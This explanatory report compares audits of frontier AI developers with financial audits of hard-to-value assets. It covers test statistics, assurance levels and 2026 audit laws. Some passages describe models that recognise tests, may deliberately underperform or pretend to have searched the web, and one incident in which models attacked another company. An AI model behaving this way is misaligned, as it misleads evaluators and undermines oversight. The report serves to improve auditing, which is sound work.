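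METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks, but warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is the cost of paying skilled people to do the tasks, which METR needs in order to know how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If models keep improving at the current rate, the tasks may be useful for only a few months.

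The human times are uncertain. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in these times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's measurements are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a fixed limit, which is what most safety claims are about.

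Many important abilities also can't be tested with tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can still measure large improvements over current models, but experts have to grade the results and may disagree. The findings suggest that assessors cannot yet rely on AI to design harder tests, even though automated auditors can carry out many investigations cheaply.

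### Models that suspect a test

Harder tests do not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be under evaluation.

A model may well behave the same whether or not it considers that it might be in a test. But when suspicion is this common, testers have very few runs without it for comparison. If a model showed no suspicion in 40 of 1,000 runs and behaved well in all 40, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 7% for such runs. Even in those runs, the model might have had suspicions that it did not write down.

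Evaluation awareness can undermine tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report raises the possibility that a model could deliberately underperform. The company has responded by building more realistic tests, some based on transcripts of real work inside Anthropic, and it plans to keep other lines of evidence too. An outside assessor would probably need some of those transcripts to build equally realistic tests, and only Anthropic can provide them.

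## Where testing a model differs from valuing an asset

Outsiders face much the same problem when a bank values its own private loans as when a developer vouches for its own model. The company holds most of the information, builds the argument and chooses the assumptions, and outsiders must judge its figure or claim without a market price to check it against. The bank's choice of a 9% discount rate for its $400 million of loans resembles a developer's choices about which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what score would count as dangerous.

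Both kinds of claim can also depend on promises. Some accounting estimates are right only if the company later does what it says it will. The PCAOB tells auditors to check such intentions against the company's record of carrying out earlier ones, its written plans, its stated reasons and its ability to carry them out. A safety claim may depend on the developer keeping a filter switched on, and an assessor could check that promise in the same way.

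The two jobs differ in several ways that affect how much checking is useful.

| | Private loans | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What nobody can observe | An input, the right discount rate | Behaviour in uses that nobody has tested |
| What later events reveal | Repayment, default or a sale price | The rate of common failures, but little about catastrophes |
| What an outsider can rebuild | The whole valuation | The tests, but not the model |
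| Date of the claim | The date of the accounts | Often none, while models, tools and filters change |
| Response to examination | None | The model may behave differently |
| Size of an important error | A sum of money | No agreed scale |

### From 2,000 tests to a billion uses

The auditor cannot find the right discount rate for the loans by recalculating. A model's outputs are much easier to observe, because anyone with access can ask it the same question a thousand times. But its future use will differ from the tests in scale and kind.

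Suppose an assessor runs 2,000 tests and sees no failures. The sample formula that auditors use then gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a rate of 0.15% would mean 1.5 million failures in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

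Even the 0.15% limit assumes the tests are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much related prompts weaken a result. If the 2,000 tests come in families of 25 variants with modestly correlated results (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much information as 590 separate tests. The limit then rises to roughly 0.5%, or 5 million failures in a billion uses.

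Developers' published results often do not allow even this calculation. A reported failure rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate if the developer leaves out the number of tests, and it may be rounded, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out. Some published counts also use units that do not fit the formula. One Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a Gemini report treats a task as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. In nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Developers already have these numbers, so publishing them would take almost no work.

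The difference in kind is more serious, because a clean result limits the failure rate in use only if the tests resemble use. If the 2,000 tests represent nine-tenths of real use well, but the other tenth consists of long tasks unlike any of them, a 5% failure rate on those tasks would cause 5 million failures in a billion uses. More tests of the same kind would not reveal them. Kaur compared two widely used public test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and real attackers' prompts may be much closer to the tests, which imitate attacks.

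### Testing on real conversations

Developers can narrow this gap by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic to check the predictions.

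The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. In a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. But the simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones an assessor most needs to know about.

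Outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation without the developer's help. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Access to recent conversations therefore makes the predictions noticeably better, but a simulation of 1 million conversations still has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

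*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes several ways of estimating rare events that researchers have adapted to language models. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, instead of only checking whether it did so once. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference.

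These methods go much further than plain sampling, but Jones and colleagues tested theirs only up to about a thousand times the number of queries examined. With 2,000 tests, that covers about 2 million uses, which is far short of a billion. They also took most of their measurements from the probabilities the model assigns to words, which an assessor with only black-box access cannot see.

### What later events can confirm

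Sale prices provide a good test of commercial property appraisals. Cannon and Cole, in *How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?*, studied American properties sold between 1984 and 2010. On average, the appraisals were more than 12% above or below the sale price two quarters later. With thousands of sales, the study could also detect a bias that no single sale could have revealed. Appraisals lagged behind the market, so they were too low when prices were rising and too high when they were falling.

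The check works only if the estimate was made before the outcome was known. Deppner, von Ahlefeldt-Dehn and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals*, found that the last appraisal exactly matched the sale price for 47% of 12,956 sold properties. The parties had apparently already agreed on a price, which the owner then reported as the market value, so Deppner and colleagues had to use earlier appraisals. Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates.

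An assessor can check predictions of common misbehaviour in this way soon after a model's release, but has no such test for a claim about catastrophes. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, a critic puts it at 1 in 20, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely to be right. A year without a catastrophe lowers the observer's confidence in the critic from 50% to 49%. After ten such years, that confidence would still be 38%, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

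Engineers faced this problem before frontier AI models existed. If the only evidence of a system's reliability is that it has run for a year without failing, its chance of getting through a second year is only about even. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* notes that suppliers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is reliable enough.

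Outside assessors therefore cannot do a light check before release and rely on later events to reveal their mistakes. They can learn more from near misses than from years without incidents. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from safety engineering, where near misses are often early signs of failures that later cause serious harm. An assessor should probably set aside time to review the developer's incident records even when the test results look good.

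### Rebuilding the valuation but not the model

The auditor of the loans can build an independent valuation from the contracts and market interest rates. To do the same for a frontier model, an assessor would have to retrain it, which would take the developer's data and code and a great deal of computing power. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, or even basic documents about how the developer trained the model.

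The assessor can still rebuild the developer's tests, and this may be enough to check a claim about a test result. But rebuilding tests or adding new ones does little to check claims about how the developer made the model, such as a claim that it removed dangerous material from the training data. To check those, an assessor has to examine records and question staff.

### Findings that go out of date

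An asset's value in a company's accounts refers to a particular date. The PCAOB accepts later events as evidence only to the extent that they reflect conditions on that date. If a borrower runs into unforeseeable trouble in March, the loan's value in the December accounts may still have been right. A safety claim is different because people rely on it for as long as they use the model.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can add a tool, relax a filter or change the model's hidden instructions without releasing a new model. Developers have updated models while evaluators were testing them, which invalidated the earlier results, and some providers have switched to weaker models without notice when their systems were overloaded. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while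 a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of this.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing behaviour automatically. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them changed. But nobody has agreed how large a change has to be before it invalidates a finding.

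Suppose an assessor has 40 days a year, and the developer makes an important change to its filters every month. If the assessor spends all 40 days on one thorough test, the results will be out of date after about a month. The assessor could instead spend 28 days building automated tests and one day rerunning them after each of the 12 changes. For filters, the second plan seems clearly better. The single thorough test makes more sense for a model's underlying abilities, which usually change less between releases.

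Findings about governance stay valid longest and cost least, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), but they can fail to reflect how the system actually works. An assessor on a small budget may be tempted to concentrate on them, and could confirm that the right people approved a filter without discovering that it no longer works.

### Tests that a model can recognise

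A loan stays the same when an auditor examines it, even if the bank's managers behave differently, but a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and close to that share of simulated conversations. Assessors who want to know how a model tends to behave would therefore do better to make a few tests realistic than to run many more artificial ones.

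### Harm without a money scale

Financial auditors measure errors in money, so they can add up errors from different accounts and compare the total with a limit such as $5 million. The PCAOB has auditors check a company's estimates for bias both individually and in total. But there is no agreed way to add a slightly higher risk of a biological attack to a slightly higher risk of a power cut.

Kaur suggests basing the amount of testing on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose it is 100 times worse, and a regulator initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of cases and a safe one fails half as often, the regulator needs 915 tests with no failures before release. If an unsafe model fails in only 0.01% of cases, and a safe one still fails half as often, the regulator needs 92,097.

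The number of tests again depends far more on the failure rate than on strictness. Raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of tests, so agreeing on a failure rate for each kind of harm would do more to settle the depth of an audit than agreeing on what the harm would cost.

### Abstraction errors

An assessor can judge one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

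*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an assessor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Besides its public product, a developer may have research models, early versions for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions. One example is the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off.

*Configuration drift* means the system in use no longer matches the one the assessor tested. The model may be the same, but the developer has changed a filter, a tool or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

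Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety*. A model might refuse a harmful request in one conversation but give out the necessary pieces over several. An assessor who tests only the model could also overstate the company's risk, because strong controls may keep that risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

The fourth error, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A developer may protect its public product well but store the model's weights insecurely. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the product's filters, so a favourable report on those filters would be weak evidence about the risk from theft. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

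Financial auditors can make similar mistakes, as the Citigroup example showed, but they start from accounts that are supposed to cover the whole company. AI developers have no equivalent record of every model and where it runs. The closest proposal is compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's computing power with its declared training runs and other uses. A large gap could point to an undeclared model.

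Examining a whole company is hard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems as a whole, found that many of the audits it covered gathered evidence about separate components, and that about two-thirds of all the audits were only concepts or proposals. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. With a fixed budget, an assessor has to give up some precision about each part to learn more about the whole. It seems sensible to begin with a list of the developer's models, where they run and which protections apply, because without one an assessor can't tell which parts to test in depth.

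### What carries over from finance

The evidence from banks supports doing more work on claims that are harder to verify. Auditing standards require this extra work, and American banks with more Level 3 assets paid higher audit fees. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a claim that depends on more assumptions gives an assessor more to check. The reasoning fails only when the assessor has no method that could expose an error in the claim.

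The limits on assurance also apply to testing a model. Like the auditor of the loans, an assessor who finds no failures in 2,000 tests can honestly report only a range, here a failure rate below 0.15% on tasks like those tested.

The size of the effect in bank audits is no basis for setting an AI assessor's budget. The rough estimate that a Level 3 asset costs two to three times as much to audit as an ordinary one comes from a profession that has settled methods, measures errors in money and faces lawsuits when it gets things wrong. AI assessors have little of this, and the number of tests they need depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

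Sampling methods from financial auditing apply only partly to models, because an auditor can draw items from a complete list of past transactions, but nobody has a list of a model's future uses. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers one way to adapt sampling. The tester draws inputs at random from the expected pattern of use, keeps updating an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of failure, and stops once that limit falls below a chosen threshold. This would work well for common failures in ordinary use, but less well for attacks, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that ordinary users would never try.

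### Where model testing is easier

Model assessors also have advantages over financial auditors. They can run the same model a thousand times, switch a filter on and off, or give the previous version identical tasks, while an auditor cannot sell the same loans a thousand times to see how the price varies. For failures that happen about once in a hundred uses, a few hundred independent and realistic tests are enough, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are large enough for that.

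Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per attempt. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur supposes that a team of experts would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a search for a 0.1% failure rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial because the experts learn from each prompt before they write the next. An assessor could check the 90% figure by having the team attack models known to be unsafe.

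But repeating a test is quick only when a computer can run it and grade the answers. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, and repeating it for a new model would take another eight.

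## Proposed levels of audit depth and what laws require

Developers and outside assessors still mostly negotiate the depth of a check. During 2026, researchers proposed grades for how thorough a check is, Illinois passed the first state law requiring audits of frontier developers, and six companies promised the White House they would use outside auditors. Auditors of company accounts have to gather more evidence when a figure is harder to verify, but the new proposals and rules for AI mostly tie the amount of checking to other factors, such as the size of the model or the date.

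### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, favourable or not. At higher levels the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
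| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety arguments; records of incidents; staff from several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
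| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a way of cheating that the designers of the checks do not know about |

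An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in filters, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will probably miss abilities that appear only with skilled elicitation, and it cannot detect deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a short engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Brundage and colleagues include this level because it provides more evidence than the developer's self-assessment.

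At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The work includes repeating some of the developer's tests, checking whether the model deliberately underperforms, and confirming that the audited model is the one in public use. An audit at this level can expose careless work, selective reporting of good results, and practices that depart from company policy in the areas the auditor samples, but it would probably miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

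AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant for readers who do not trust the developer. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system, reviews major decisions as the developer makes them, and compares the developer's computing power with its declared uses. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch most concealment, but accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 therefore borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Its inspectors would take samples of hardware apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to people who report undeclared computing power. It could be used to check that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

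The contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off illustrate how the levels would differ in practice. An AAL-1 assessor who tested only the public product would have found nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the gap only if the sample included those platforms, while an AAL-3 auditor who could see every deployment would have been much more likely to find it. Audits at the lower levels could have missed the gap even if everyone at the company was honest, so a higher level can be worthwhile even when the auditor trusts the developer.

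Higher audit levels help less with doubts that the developer shares. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain about unknown weaknesses in the best methods for making models behave as intended. An auditor could have full access to an honest company and still not know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. White-box access may help, though it helped only modestly in AuditBench. For a claim about a model's tendencies, an audit at a higher level would mainly establish that the developer had not misled the auditor.

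### What the levels would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these estimates as loose and very uncertain.

The cost of one investigation suggests that the lower figures may be too low for some work. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Even without salaries, that is within the cost range for a whole AAL-1 audit. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, which could have given the investigation some of the same blind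 spots.

These costs are still small compared with the harms in question. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, among other criteria. A $1 million AAL-2 audit costs $550,000 more than a $450,000 AAL-1 audit. The extra work would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $1 billion loss by about 1 in 1,800, assuming the developer fixes the problems the auditor finds.

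A lack of ready methods is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that assessors could already carry out AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments started soon.

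Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company might count as one of the most advanced if, during the past year, it had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They deliberately do not assign levels to more specific cases, because they think doing so is neither desirable nor realistic yet. Audits that provide more confidence cost more, and many factors affect how much confidence is worth paying for.

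Their two general reasons for choosing a higher level are greater concern about a risk and strong incentives for the company to cut corners. The difficulty of assessing a claim matters only indirectly, because an auditor cannot reach a confident conclusion at a level that does not provide the necessary evidence.

A single level for a whole company can also hide large differences in how certain the auditor is about each claim. An AAL-2 auditor could be almost certain that a model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, but very unsure whether the model could help someone develop a new pathogen. A reader who saw only the level might trust both conclusions equally.

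### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tie the depth of an evaluation mainly to how far a model's capabilities have advanced. Their lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information. They suggest it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk to society. AL2 adds access to some internals and substantial information about the model, and might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

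AL1 to AL3 involve roughly the same access to the model as AAL-1 to AAL-3, but cover much less. An evaluator could have AL3 access to a single model for a week and learn nothing about the rest of the company.

Giving every evaluator AL3 access would have drawbacks. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. One who can retrain the model, or use a version that never refuses, could misuse it or leak ways around its filters. Evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Developers' staff also have to spend time supervising evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit most of these problems with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Developers can also let evaluators study a model's internals through a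 controlled interface without giving them a copy of the weights.

A model's novelty is a reasonable guide to how deep its audit should be, because much of the evidence about an old model still applies to a new one that closely resembles it. Novelty also partly reflects how hard a claim is to verify. After a large jump in capability, a model may pass nearly every existing test, as METR found, and testers can no longer show where its abilities end.

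But an evaluator may not know how novel a model is until after the testing. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raise a capability score by 7% would nearly double it, though each one might look minor. It would be better to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders examined thoroughly. Some claims are hard to verify even when the model isn't novel. For example, a claim that a model rarely tries to escape its sandbox is about as hard to check for the fifth version as for the first.

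### Minimum conditions, the industry's view and the European code

The AEF-1 standard comes closer to making access depend on the claim. One of its minimum conditions for external evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator might need only the same model version and prompts to check a test score, but could need access to the model's internals to check a claim that it has no hidden aims. The condition does not cover how much time the evaluator should have or how many tests they should run. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard also does not specify when each method of access is necessary.

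The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats outside assessment as a complement to the developers' own work. This view fits the audit risk model, in which good internal controls let an auditor do less. It is harder to defend if the outside assessor relies on developer tests whose quality nobody has checked. Still, assessors tend to rerun results close to a threshold, which is a sensible use of effort because those claims are the hardest to confirm by sampling.

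The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process. Charnock and colleagues believe these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they expect the standards to change over time. The code does not specify how much access each one requires, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about it.

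The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also lets a developer do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a risk assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The exception for similar models depends on novelty, as the access levels do, and avoids work that would probably reveal little. However, the developer has to show that the new model is about as safe as the old one, and that may be the claim an outsider should check. The exception for failed searches could reduce checking of the claims that are hardest to check. For example, a claim about Anthropic's higher biological-weapons threshold may need a leading specialist to evaluate it, and few such specialists may be both available and independent of Anthropic.

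### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large developers, but neither state requires such audits.

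The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027. The law covers developers anywhere in the world if people in Illinois can use their models.

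These thresholds are easy to apply but are a poor guide to how much checking a model needs. A company with $400 million in revenue would be exempt from the audit even if it had the most capable model in the world. A much larger company would also be exempt if it kept every model just below 10^26 operations. The second exemption could matter more as developers find ways to train better models with less computing power. Brundage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining frontier AI by capability.

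Audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read documents on site or by limiting notes and copies. The Act does not specifically mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that the model counts as necessary material, but a developer might disagree.

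The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's main section, explain any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the methods and information used, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This is mainly an audit of policy claims, which are among the easier safety claims to check. The section requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the framework calls for a biological-weapons test before each release, the auditor can check that the developer ran one. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply fully with a framework that accepts a high level of risk.

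But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section might have to consider whether the developer's safety claims are true. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor may only need to find that the developer had good grounds for them. A bank's discount rate, similarly, can be reasonable even if it later turns out to be wrong. The harder a claim is to verify, the more statements about it could pass as reasonable.

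The Illinois Act does not set a minimum number of hours or tests, or specify whether assurance must be limited or reasonable. Auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standard exists yet for frontier AI. If auditors borrow the standards used for company accounts, they will have to gather more evidence for riskier and more uncertain claims. Illinois could then get deeper checks of those claims, even though the Act does not mention deeper checks.

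A developer has one audit a year, whether it releases six models or none. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but the Act does not require an auditor to check these first. However, a fixed yearly audit is the kind of advance commitment that restores honest behaviour in Avenhaus's inspection games.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to have an audit, makes a forbidden false statement or does not follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the first audit could therefore cost no more than an AAL-2 audit. If a false claim would earn a developer $10 million and the only penalty were a $1 million fine, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 91% to make lying unprofitable, by the formula for inspection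 games. Damage to the company's reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

### California and Virginia

California has so far concentrated on who may audit AI, which is also disputed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. One of them, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and can remain independent of the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

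SB 813 states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but it may give them a reason to. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

An earlier draft would have gone further in setting the depth of audits. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it called for a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard", which would have covered the safety, reliability and foreseeable risks of a system in operation. The final law has neither standard and leaves auditors to propose their own methods.

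The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and their reports must include a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct to the state, which may remove an auditor from the register. These rules could improve audit quality, but they do not determine how much an auditor should examine.

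Virginia does not yet require AI audits, so its law sets no audit depth. HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, October 2026).

### The White House accord and federal law

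The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 provides for an outside check in very general terms. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This wording makes the company's own intentions the standard. If a company designed its monitoring to review one conversation in a thousand, an auditor could confirm that it did so without asking whether that was enough.

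The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text also says that turning the commitments into law may later make sense.

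A separate voluntary framework from August 2026 lets the federal government review frontier models. Its terms were not public when Nolan (2026) published *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, so outsiders could not tell which models would get the most thorough reviews, or why.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, could determine how free states are to require audits. As introduced, it would bar new obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed a revision on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand. The question will go to a new, Democratic-led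 House in January.

Illinois has already prepared for a federal law. Developers may follow federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois finds that those rules require equivalent or stricter audits, among other conditions. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because it has no requirements.

### What decides the amount of checking

The rules and proposals differ both in what brings about an outside check and in what sets its depth.

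| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What brings about a check | What sets its depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | Being a frontier developer | Stakes, incentives to cut corners, and cost |
| AL1 to AL3 | Proposal | Not covered | Mainly novelty and risk |
| AEF-1 | Standard for evaluators | Not covered | For access, what the evaluator is assessing |
| EU code of practice | In use by developers that sign it | A model with serious risks, unless an exception applies | "Appropriate" access and adequate time |
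| Illinois Act | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Computing power and revenue, then the calendar | The auditor's judgement and accepted standards |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 2028 | Nothing in the law | Methods that auditors propose |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; register due by 2029 | Nothing in the law | Not covered |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study of licensing under way | Nothing yet | Not covered |
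| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | The company's promise | The company and its auditor |

Some safety claims take much more work to check than others. Suppose a developer claims that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly and that it tries to escape its sandbox in fewer than 0.1% of tasks. An assessor might check the first claim in a few days by rerunning the test. Confirming the second would take thousands of independent tests without an escape attempt, and even those results could be misleading if the model recognised that it was being tested.

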